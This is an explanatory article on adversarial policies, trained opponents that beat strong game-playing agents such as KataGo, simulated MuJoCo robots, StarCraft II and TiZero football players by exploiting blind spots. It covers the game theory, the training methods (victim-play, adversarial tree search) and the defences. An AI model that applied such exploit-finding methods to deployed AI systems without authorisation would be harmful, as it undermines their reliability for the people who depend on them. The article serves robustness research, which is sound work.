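# Adversarial policies that defeat superhuman game-playing agents

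## What is an adversarial policy, and how can a weak player beat a stronger one?

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that a computer has learned solely to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. It uses only legal moves and wins by drawing the victim into errors, so it can be poor at the game in general. Most victims studied are programs that learned by playing against current or earlier versions of themselves (self-play), and some play better than any human.

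The best-known case comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial policy that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, at settings where KataGo is stronger than the best professionals. The policy is otherwise a weak player. A Go novice on the team played it by hand and won by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 points as White. The team also ran it for a month on KGS, a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

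These results are possible because playing strength need not be a single scale, so a player can beat a strong opponent without being stronger overall. The game-theoretic explanation starts with a victim whose policy does not change.

### Playing against a frozen opponent

Go is a two-player zero-sum game in which a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so the adversary gains exactly what the victim loses. A good player normally has to allow for anything an opponent might do, but an attacker who knows that the opponent's way of playing is fixed has an easier task.

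Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set this out formally before attacking simulated robots, which lost to opponents that simply fell over. In their notation the game is in some state $s$, the adversary picks an action $a_\alpha$, the victim picks an action $a_\nu$, and a transition rule $T$ gives the next state. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each state. Suppose the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is frozen, meaning that the victim learns nothing while the adversary trains. Its action in any state then comes from a fixed distribution, and the attacker can fold that distribution into the rules of the environment:

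$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s).$$

The same substitution works for the reward. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting in an environment that responds by fixed (possibly random) rules. In Go, the adversary places a stone, the victim replies, and the adversary treats the resulting board as the environment's response to its move. The attacker then looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ with the highest expected sum of rewards against this victim alone. This is an ordinary problem of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward signal. Gleave and colleagues gave a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

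The assumption of a frozen victim often holds for real systems. Companies commonly deploy a trained model with fixed weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts), and in safety-critical settings it is standard to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot bring in new faults. An attacker can practise against such a system for as long as it stays in service.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker can see of the victim. In the robot experiments, the attacker had black-box access, meaning it could observe the victim's actions as often as it wanted but not its weights or internal activations. Wang and colleagues used gray-box access, meaning they could feed any position to KataGo's network and read its outputs, still without using the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the victim has gray-box access. It lets an adversary predict the victim's likely replies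 while planning a move. With either kind of access, the adversary has only the powers of a normal player during the game itself.

### Best responses and exploitability

The policy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent is the best response to that opponent. To measure how badly it hurts the victim one needs a reference point, and zero-sum games supply one. Each player has some payoff that perfect play guarantees against every possible opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write it as the point where two calculations agree:

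$$u_\alpha^{*}=\max_{\pi_\alpha}\min_{\pi_\nu}u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)=\min_{\pi_\nu}\max_{\pi_\alpha}u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu).$$

Here $u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)$ is the attacker's expected payoff when the attacker plays $\pi_\alpha$ and the victim plays $\pi_\nu$, and for the moment both sides are free to choose. In the max-min calculation the attacker picks the policy whose worst case is least bad. In the min-max calculation the victim picks the policy that holds the attacker's best case down. Their common result, $u_\alpha^{*}$, is the value of the game to the attacker. The exploitability of a victim is the amount by which a best response beats the value. In the form that Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use for poker-like games, it is

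$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_\nu)=\max_{\pi_\alpha}u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)-u_\alpha^{*},$$

which is the attacker's highest expected payoff against the frozen victim, minus the attacker's payoff when both sides play perfectly. The quantity is never negative, and it is zero only for a victim that no opponent can push below the game's value.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through. Perfect play there is to choose each option a third of the time, and the value is 0. Take a victim that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The attacker's expected payoffs per game are:

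| Attacker always plays | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Mixing the three options only averages these totals, so always playing paper is the best response, and the victim's exploitability is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25.

Constant paper loses every game to constant scissors, so its exploitability is 1, four times that of the victim it beats. Constant scissors, in turn, loses to the victim, as the last row of the table shows. Paper therefore beats the victim, the victim beats scissors, and scissors beats paper, the same kind of cycle that the adversary, KataGo and the novice form. Both cycles can occur because a best response is chosen only to exploit one opponent's habits, so it may be weak against others.

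Li and Huang measured this fragility in Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker. They compared two responses to one opponent that strayed from perfect play in many small ways. One was a full best response, and the other was a hedged response computed as if the opponent would keep to its known habits only half the time. The hedged response kept 46% of the full best response's extra winnings and had only 6% of its exploitability.

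Exploitability alone can fail to distinguish a strong program from a weak one. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time. They therefore propose also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training it takes. This second measure is more informative for a program like KataGo, because nobody supposed that it played perfectly and the open question was whether anyone could find its errors with reasonable effort.

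### Why a trained adversary gives only a lower bound

Computing an exact best response means going through the whole tree of possible games. Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points in Go at about $10^{170}$, so exact calculation is out of the question, and researchers train an adversary by reinforcement learning instead. The trained adversary may miss the victim's worst weakness, or find it and exploit it clumsily. Whatever it wins above the game's value, a true best response would win at least as much. Its score is therefore a lower bound on exploitability. (Strictly this holds for its true average score, since a win rate over a finite number of games also carries sampling error.)

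The gap can be small or large. Timbers and colleagues tested their method in games where the exact value is known. Their trained attacker recovered 93% of that value against one learned agent in Leduc poker, but only 69% in a much larger version of poker against a very simple opponent that always calls. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a paper on systems with thousands of agents, describes a partial remedy, which is to train three best responses by different methods and keep the highest score. This raises the bound but does not make it exact.

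A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack can fail even when there is one if the attacker trained too briefly or by the wrong method.

### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones of their own colour on the intersections of a grid, which is 19 by 19 in the standard game. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group, however large, and removes its stones from the board.

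A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and the first stone placed on either point would have no liberties. A group that cannot form such a shape, escape, or capture its attackers is dead even while its stones remain on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the area scoring common in computer Go, each side counts its stones on the board and its territory, the empty points that only its own stones enclose. White receives a fixed number of points as compensation for moving second, which was 6.5 in the games that Wang and colleagues ran.

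At the end of a game, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues based their scoring on the Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple rule set written for computers, which has no such step. Under these rules, a dead enemy stone left uncaptured in a player's area can stop that area from counting as territory, so a player who passes too early can lose points.

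### How the programs learn and choose moves

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. In self-play training, KataGo plays both sides of a very large number of games. Training then adjusts the value head to predict who won, and the policy head to reproduce the move choices KataGo reached after looking ahead. Each round should yield a slightly better player, which generates slightly better games for the next round. Self-play provably approaches perfect play under idealised conditions, but this guarantee does not extend to programs like KataGo.

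An imitation agent learns from records of games between people, without playing an opponent. For each recorded position, training adjusts the agent's network until it gives a high probability to the move the person made, whether or not that move was good.

A network of either kind can choose moves directly from its policy head. Strong programs add tree search, which examines possible continuations before choosing a move. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that most such programs share. Starting from the current position, the search follows promising moves through the positions already in the tree (selection). When it reaches a new position, it adds that position to the tree (expansion), evaluates it with the value head (evaluation), and passes the result back up to every position along the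 path (backup). Each examined position counts as one visit. The number of visits per move is the program's search budget, and a budget of one visit means the program does no search.

The selection step matters for what follows. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, when the program itself is to move at position $x$, the search steps to the follow-up position $c$ with the highest score

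$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value found so far among the positions in the branch that starts at $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move that leads there, $S$ is the number of positions already in a branch, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that have been explored less. But the second term is proportional to $\hat\pi(c)$, so if the policy head gives the winning move a probability near zero, the search may use its whole budget without ever trying it. Search refines the network's judgement but still depends on it. In tests against specialised engines, Li and colleagues found that better search could not make up for missing knowledge in the evaluation.

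### Two neighbouring kinds of attack

Earlier work on fooling game-playing agents mostly altered the victim's observations directly, for example by adding faint noise to an agent's screen image. This requires access to the victim's inputs, which an opponent rarely has. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian near a self-driving car, who can change what the camera sees by stepping into the road but cannot change arbitrary pixels or make a building vanish. An adversarial policy likewise influences the victim's observations only by acting in the shared environment.

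Another approach leaves the inputs accurate but places the victim in a position it would not have reached on its own. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in Go in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They added one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from real game records and checked whether a program that had judged the original position correctly now made a mistake. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay inside territory that already belonged to one side and changed the chance of winning, as estimated by KataGo at 800 visits, by no more than 0.1. In one example, Black can kill a group of white stones, but when two meaningless stones are added, KataGo with 50 visits instead rescues four of its own stones elsewhere, a mistake that amateurs can recognize.

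Against networks playing without search, attacks with up to two added stones produced a losing move in more than 90% of games for all four programs tested, including KataGo. When KataGo searched with 50 visits, on 19 games that an earlier program had played against itself, the attack still made it play a losing move in 68% of games and badly misjudge the winning chances in 58%. These figures do not measure how often KataGo errs on a randomly altered board, because a game counted as a success if the attack worked on a single position in it, and the average game offered about 600,000 altered positions to try. Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 cases and quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. When they saw the original best move alongside the new one, they recognised the new move as wrong every time for networks without search, but only 70% of the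 time for programs with search, whose errors were subtler.

Wang and colleagues object that the setup is unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and the added stones appear in that history as though KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could dictate the victim's moves could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues' data partly support the objection. They noticed that the programs relied heavily on the last move played, and when they averaged the network's output over two orderings of the history, the success rate of one-stone attacks on KataGo's moves, without search, fell from 84% to 58%. With two stones, it fell only from 100% to 89%, so the odd history cannot fully explain the attacks' success.

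Lan and colleagues could find bad positions but could not steer a program into them, which they acknowledge as their main limitation. An adversarial policy has to do this from an empty board, against an opponent that chooses its own moves. Lan and colleagues added that the first adversary trained against KataGo did not settle the matter, because it won only under computer scoring and would have lost under the human convention for dead stones. This criticism does not apply to the adversary described at the start of this section, which wins by capturing a large group.

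### Telling an exploit from superior skill

A program that beats KataGo might just be better at Go. For example, KataGo with more training or deeper search would beat the original version without exposing any particular flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore measure how much compute the adversary uses in training and play, as well as its win rate. They also look for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary.

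This pattern is called non-transitivity. In a transitive game, one can rank all policies so that the higher-ranked always beats the lower, and a stronger player trained by a better method would rank at the top. A policy that beats the top player but loses to a beginner fits nowhere in such a ranking, which suggests that it wins because of something peculiar to the victim. Go had seemed unlikely to contain such cycles, since professionals reliably beat amateurs, who reliably beat novices.

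For KataGo, the evidence for the three parts of the test is not equally direct. More than a thousand recorded games show that the adversary beats KataGo. The evidence that it loses to people is the novice author's games and the beginner's rank on the public server. Against people, however, the adversary planned its moves as if its opponents were KataGo without search, and a correct model of them might have helped it. Wang and colleagues doubt it would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some older versions of KataGo.

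KataGo's superiority to professionals is partly inferred. ELF OpenGo, another Go program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. Wang and colleagues linked KataGo to ELF OpenGo through matches between programs and converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts how often each will win. This put KataGo at about 4,500 with 512 visits per move, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. The calculation assumes that strength is transitive, as the paper acknowledges, and the adversary is a direct counterexample. The assumption is still reasonable for opponents who are trying to play Go well, and the margin of more than 600 points leaves room for considerable error.

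## How did robots that fell over beat trained opponents in simulated sports?

Before the attack on KataGo, Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies for games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. Their adversarial blocker dropped to the ground and never stood up, yet it won 86% of its games. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, won 47% against the same runner.

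### The games and the players

The robots are jointed bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. At each timestep, a short slice of simulated time, a policy network receives the position, velocity and contact forces of its own robot's joints, plus the positions of the opponent's joints, and outputs a movement. There is no camera, so the opponent reaches the network only as a list of numbers. A game that nobody has won by the time limit is a draw. The experiments used four games:

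| Game | How to win | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | A humanoid takes a penalty kick against a goalkeeper. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed close to its goal. | 3 kickers |
| You Shall Not Pass | A humanoid runner wins by reaching the finish line, and a blocker wins by preventing this. | 1 runner |
| Sumo Humans | Two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a robot wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen. | 3 wrestlers |
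| Sumo Ants | The same contest between four-legged robots. | 4 wrestlers |

Bansal and colleagues created these games in 2018 and released trained players for them. Each player learned by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, over 680 to 1,360 million timesteps. Gleave and colleagues kept these players fixed and trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victim's training, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The reward depended only on whether the adversary won or lost, not on whether it blocked, tackled or stayed upright.

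Because the outcome of such training depends partly on chance, the team trained five adversaries against each victim, from different random starting points, and reported the win rate of the best one over 1,000 games. For comparison, the victims also played normal opponents trained through self-play, a robot that moved at random, and a limp robot that exerted no force.

In You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, the adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position. The runner lost its balance and fell without being touched. A robot that falls in Sumo Humans loses at once, so the adversary there learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. It won 88% of games against one victim, which fell over while trying to tackle it. It won 62% and 45% against the other two victims, less than the best normal opponents did. The adversaries did poorly in Sumo Ants.

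### Why the runner fell

To rule out the possibility that the fallen robot won simply by being in the runner's way, Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" runner. It used the same network, but its input for the opponent's joint positions was fixed at a typical starting pose, so it acted as if the blocker were still standing where it began. The masked runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary. If the adversary had been winning by obstruction, a runner that could not see it should have done worse.

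Seeing the opponent does help the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% against the sighted runner to 78% against the masked one. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help, but the trained runner could not ignore the adversary's posture. The results also form a kind of cycle, in which the adversary beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner does better than the masked one against normal blockers, and the masked runner beats the adversary. This cycle is looser than the one in Go because two runners cannot play each other and can only be compared by how they do against normal blockers.

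The adversary in You Shall Not Pass must have found particular movements that make the runner fail, because unfamiliarity alone does not explain the runner's losses. A blocker on the floor was probably new to the runner, since its self-play opponents presumably did not lie down at the start of the game. But the random and limp robots were unfamiliar too, and they won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the two Sumo games. The result from You Shall Not Pass is the most informative because a limp humanoid also ends up on the floor, and the runner easily got past it. The low win rate in Sumo Humans is weaker evidence, because a limp or flailing humanoid soon falls and loses whatever its opponent does.

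The team then recorded 128 internal activations per timestep from each victim's network while it played one normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model of which combinations were usual. Activations recorded against the adversary were the least probable under this model. Those recorded against the random robot were only slightly more probable, yet the random robot rarely won. Unusual activations therefore accompany the victims' failure but cannot by themselves explain it. In Sumo Humans, even normal opponents not used to fit the model produced activations as improbable as those recorded against the random robot. Activations recorded against the adversary were, however, more widely scattered than those recorded against the random robot, at least in the one kicker that the team plotted in most detail.

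Research on image classifiers had suggested that they are easier to fool when their inputs contain more numbers. Gleave and colleagues proposed that a victim is likewise easier to fool when the adversary controls more of its inputs, which are the positions of the adversary's joints. The adversary controls 24 of these inputs in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, and adversaries did much better in Sumo Humans. This agrees with the hypothesis, but it compares only two robots, and they also differ in other ways. The four-legged ant is harder to topple than the two-legged humanoid, so there may be fewer ways to make it lose. A test that kept one body and varied how much of the opponent the victim observes would separate the two explanations.

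The victims had seemed robust because in self-play they had faced only familiar kinds of opponents. Self-play can settle at a point where neither player gains from a small change in its policy, even though a very different policy would win easily. An adversary trained from a random network doesn't start near that point, so it can find the very different policy. The runner did much worse against the adversary than against its self-play opponent, which shows that the self-play pair had not reached a true equilibrium, where no change of any size would help either player.

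### How often the attack succeeds

The 86% figure comes from the best of five training runs. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack on the runner from eight random starts and found an average win rate only slightly above 50%, hardly better than the normal blocker's 47% in the original tests. They attributed the difference from 86% to the choice of starting states. The average is a better guide to how reliably the method works, but 86% is a fair measure of the risk to the victim because an attacker can train several adversaries and keep the best.

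Wu and colleagues argued that PPO does nothing to look for the victim's weaknesses and only discovers them by trial and error. They therefore trained two further networks on the observed games. One predicts what the victim will observe next, and the other predicts how it will act on that observation. With these, the attacker can estimate what would have happened if the adversary had moved differently, and can add a term to the training objective:

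$$L=\lVert \hat a_\nu-a_\nu\rVert-\lVert \hat o_\nu-o_\nu\rVert .$$

Here $a_\nu$ and $o_\nu$ are the victim's actual next action and observation, and $\hat a_\nu$ and $\hat o_\nu$ are the predictions for the alternative move. The term is large when a small change in what the victim observes causes a large change in what it does. The method weights this term at each timestep according to an estimate of how much the victim's action depends on the adversary then.

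The average win rate against the runner rose from about 50% to about 60%, and the adversary reached 50% after 11 million timesteps instead of 20 million. The win rate was only about 40% with random weights instead of the estimated ones, so the timing of the pressure matters. Using the victim's real network instead of the learned copy barely improved the results.

### Games in which both sides can gain

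Developers often train players with additional rewards that break the zero-sum link between one side's gain and the other's loss. In the strategy video game StarCraft II, for example, a player may earn reward for collecting resources, which does the opponent no immediate harm. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore trained adversaries to maximise the difference between the two expected rewards:

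$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\,\bigl(V^\alpha-V^\nu\bigr),$$

where $V^\alpha$ is the adversary's expected total reward and $V^\nu$ is the victim's. The attacker must know the victim's rewards during training, which black-box access to its actions does not provide. In a strictly zero-sum game the new objective is equivalent to the old one. In StarCraft II it raised the adversary's win rate from 31% to 98%.

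Guo and colleagues repeated the masking test on the old attack and the new one. With the new attack, hiding the adversary raised the share of games the runner won or drew from 26% to 98%, and the kicker's from 14% to 94%. This confirms the earlier explanation for those two games. But in StarCraft II, masking raised the victim's share only from 2% to 24%. The masked victim could still play, since it won or drew 98% of games against an adversary trained by the old method. So most of the new adversary's wins did not depend on what the victim saw of it. The new adversary may have been a better StarCraft player than the victim, in which case its 98% win rate against the unmasked victim is weak evidence of a peculiar blind spot.

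The new attack also exposed a gap in the rules of Sumo Ants. Under the original rules, a robot that falls before its opponent has touched it gets a draw. The adversary learned to throw itself down and so avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Masking made no difference, as one would expect, because the tactic does not rely on deceiving the opponent. Gleave and colleagues had changed the rule to count an untouched fall as a loss, so their Sumo results are not directly comparable with the later ones.

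### An attacker that imitates its opponent

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, gave the adversary a prediction of the victim's next action as an extra input at each timestep. The prediction comes from another network, the imitator, which learns to copy the victim from the victim's games against the adversary while the adversary trains. In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to lower the adversary's reward, which makes it a stronger copy of the victim. The victims are still the self-play robots from 2018.

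The comparison used 1,000 games per method. The table gives the share of games that each opponent won against the victim, with the combined share of wins and draws in brackets.

| Game | Normal opponent | PPO alone | Reward difference | Reward difference and enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% (29%) | 48% (49%) | 80% (80%) | 89% (90%) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% (38%) | 56% (56%) | 68% (68%) | 67% (67%) |
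| Sumo Humans | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 36% (77%) | 72% (87%) |
| Sumo Ants | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 2% (81%) | 3% (80%) |

The imitator doubled the win rate in Sumo Humans but did not improve the attack on the runner. In Sumo Ants, every adversary won fewer games than the normal opponent. The two later methods aimed for draws rather than wins, in the same way that Guo and colleagues had found.

Bui and colleagues then reversed the masking test by hiding the victim from the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%. The adversary trained with PPO alone fell only from 56% to 48%, and the one trained on the reward difference from 68% to 65%. These adversaries hardly need to watch the runner, which suggests that they perform much the same routine every time. In Sumo Humans, hiding the victim left both of these adversaries with almost no wins, whereas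 the adversary with the enhanced imitator still won 66%. But that adversary still received the imitator's predictions, so it was not fully blind.

### Retraining the victims

Gleave and colleagues tried to defend the runner by retraining it against its adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But the retrained runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Retraining it against both opponents preserved more of its old skill, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% before retraining.

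Gleave and colleagues then froze each retrained runner and attacked it again. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. Retraining had removed the runner's weakness to confusing postures, but the new adversaries tripped it by lying flat on the ground. The researchers saw this as a hopeful sign for repeated training against a wider range of opponents.

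Later results support mixed practice. When Wu and colleagues retrained the runner only on games against their adversary, it won more than 95% of those games but only 16% on average against a normal blocker. When Guo and colleagues retrained the runner on a mixture, its win rate against a normal blocker fell only from 60% to 59%.

The strength of the attack used in retraining also matters. In StarCraft II, a victim that Guo and colleagues had retrained against an older attack avoided defeat in 87% of games against that attack, but in only 4% against their own newer one. A defence can therefore look sound if its designers test it only against a weak attacker.

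### Searching for positions in simulated football

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning usually settles on one way of winning, so it reveals only one weakness at a time. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) looked for many weaknesses at once with a method called MADRID, described in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They tested it on TiZero, which controls a whole team in simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large cluster of computers, partly by self-play, and had beaten earlier programs by a wide margin.

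MADRID trains no opponent. It searches for starting positions from which a weaker team does better than TiZero would. The weaker teams are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs supplied with the game. For each position, MADRID estimates

$$\text{regret}=V(\text{weaker team},\text{TiZero})-V(\text{TiZero},\text{TiZero}),$$

where $V$ is 1 if the first team named scores, −1 if the second team scores, and 0 if there is no goal within 128 timesteps. If the weaker team scores from a position where TiZero gets no goal against a copy of itself, the regret is 1. The search repeatedly takes a saved position, shifts the players and the ball at random, and keeps the new position if its regret is higher. It does this separately for each weaker team and for 160 zones of the pitch, so that it collects many kinds of failure instead of refining a single one.

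From random positions, TiZero was better than all the weaker teams. From the positions that MADRID found, the weaker teams scored against it about 70% of the time, and in around 90% of these positions a nominally weaker team outperformed it. MADRID selected these positions because TiZero fails in them, so the figures do not measure how often it fails in ordinary matches.

Some of TiZero's errors were elementary. Its players sometimes shot into their own goal under no pressure, and they often passed to teammates who were clearly offside. They also sprinted all the time and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one example, an opponent walked slowly past three defenders with the ball and scored.

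The search does not show that an opponent could bring about these positions, and the same is true of the altered Go boards of Lan and colleagues. But an opponent could choose to dribble slowly, so a real adversarial policy may be able to exploit that weakness, though Samvelyan and colleagues did not train one.

### Physical robots and the skill of the victims

All these attacks were simulated, so the victim received exact joint positions and the attacker could easily play millions of timesteps. Recent work on robots has mostly tested another kind of attack. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes 620 physical experiments on two surgical subtasks, using tissue models in a laboratory. The attacks altered the robot's camera images and lowered its success rate by 61% on average. In *Keep on Going* (2025), a learned attacker disturbs a humanoid robot's sensor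 readings and motor commands at a few well-chosen moments, to train the controller to withstand such disturbances. Neither attacker is an opponent that can only move its own body, so these experiments don't show whether a contorted posture could topple a real robot, whose sensors are noisier and whose designers may have trained it on varied conditions.

The simulated victims were also not superhuman. Gleave and colleagues call them state-of-the-art in comparison with other trained controllers, and never measured them against people. At least some of the victims were weak at their own game. In Kick and Defend, goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won as many as 30% to 50% of penalties, so some kickers often failed to score against no real defence. These experiments cannot show whether a program trained to a far higher standard would have similar weaknesses.

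## How were programs trained to beat KataGo?

Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was superhuman, and because Go is adversarial, any mistake that is easy to find should already have lost it games in self-play, and training should then have removed it. Go players had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they later found.

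KataGo was also a practical choice because anyone can run it, and its developers publish checkpoints, or saved networks, from throughout its training. The team concentrated on Latest, their name for the strongest checkpoint that had a reliable rating at the time.

Researchers trained two adversaries against KataGo. The first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, but only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and used the same method to train the second adversary, which beats KataGo at superhuman settings.

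### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary much as KataGo itself was trained, with two changes. They replaced self-play with games against the frozen victim, and they trained the adversary only on positions where it was to move. If they had included the victim's turns, the adversary would also have learned to copy the victim. They call this procedure victim-play.

The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in Latest, and uses about a fiftieth of the arithmetic to evaluate a position. It trained on boards from 7 by 7 to the full 19 by 19, with 35% of the games at full size.

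The adversary's weights started out random, partly because copying KataGo's weights would have required more than gray-box access. Wang and colleagues also thought a random start would encourage the adversary to explore for weaknesses, while a copy of KataGo might just have become a slightly better Go player.

An adversary that starts as a random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so the results give it little to learn from. KataGo's network design helps because, besides the policy and value heads, it has extra outputs that predict, for example, the opponent's next move and who will own each point of the board at the end. These targets vary from game to game even when the adversary always loses, so it could still learn something about Go.

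### A curriculum of stronger victims

The team also began with easier victims. The first adversary trained against six KataGo checkpoints, all playing without search. It started with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and moved to a later one whenever it won more than half its games, ending with Latest.

The second adversary went through 28 training stages. The first victim was a very early KataGo network, no larger than the adversary's own. Eleven stages without search led up to Latest. After that, the victim stayed the same but searched more, from 2 visits per move up to 131,072. In the search stages, the adversary had to win more than 75% of its games before moving on.

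An adversary that beat the earliest victim did poorly against later ones, and the finished adversary, which beats Latest, does poorly against the earliest victim. Wang and colleagues conclude that different checkpoints have different weaknesses, so the adversary had to change its approach as the curriculum went on.

### Tree search that allows for the victim's mistakes

KataGo's tree search models the opponent as another KataGo. On the opponent's turns, it uses KataGo's own network to find the replies that look worst for KataGo. This is reasonable in self-play, where the opponent is a copy, but it handicaps an adversary because the search dismisses any plan that relies on the opponent blundering.

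Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search at the victim's turns. In their method, Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), the step from a position $x$ depends on who is to move:

$$
\text{next}(x)=
\begin{cases}
\text{a move sampled from } \pi_\nu(\cdot\mid x) & \text{if the victim is to move},\\[4pt]
\text{the move with the highest selection score} & \text{if the adversary is to move}.
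\end{cases}
$$

Here $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's policy head. The selection score is the one from KataGo's search, with the adversary's network supplying the probabilities and values, but its averages and position counts include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move. This matches the adversary's training, in which its network never learns from the victim's turns.

Suppose one of the adversary's possible moves wins if the victim blunders and loses if the victim plays the one good reply, and the victim's policy head gives the blunder a probability of 90%. An ordinary search that finds the good reply will value the move at close to −1, the value of a certain loss. A-MCTS values it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the adversary plays it.

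Sampling from the policy head exactly models a victim that doesn't search, apart from KataGo's averaging of its network's output over rotated and reflected copies of the board, but it underestimates a victim that does search. Wang and colleagues therefore built a second variant, which simulates the victim's full search at every victim turn in the adversary's tree. With the right settings, the only remaining error comes from randomness in the victim's search. They call the first variant, which takes less computation, A-MCTS-S (for "sample") and the second A-MCTS-R (for "recursive").

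The recursive variant multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's search budget. An adversary that examines 600 positions per move against a victim with 4,096 visits would need roughly 2.5 million evaluations (600 × 4,096) for one move. The team trained both adversaries with the sampling variant and used the recursive one only in some tests.

How much the extra accuracy helps depends on the attack. Against Latest with 8 visits, the first adversary won 15% of games with sampling and 88% with recursive simulation. Letting the sampling version search longer did not help, because its search still relied on an inaccurate model of the victim. For the finished second adversary, recursive simulation brought no improvement against victims using up to 128 visits. Its victims make the same kind of mistake with or without search, so sampling presumably predicts their moves well enough. Beyond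 128 visits, recursive simulation took too much compute to test properly, although the team saw signs that even a little simulated search helps against victims that search a lot.

The reported win rates come from games against the real victim at its full search budget. They therefore can't be inflated by errors in the model of the victim that the adversary uses to choose its moves, though such errors can weaken the attack.

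### The passing attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's Latest network playing without search. It had trained on about 92,000 games, using 20.4 days of computing on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 V100 days, so the adversary's training used at most 0.13% as much computing time.

The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how these games go. The adversary secures a small territory in one corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, where the adversary scatters a few weak stones. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo scores little for its much larger area because enemy stones remain there.

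KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and played on and won in the other three. After KataGo's last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's value head evaluated these positions almost perfectly, so a network of this design can learn to evaluate them.

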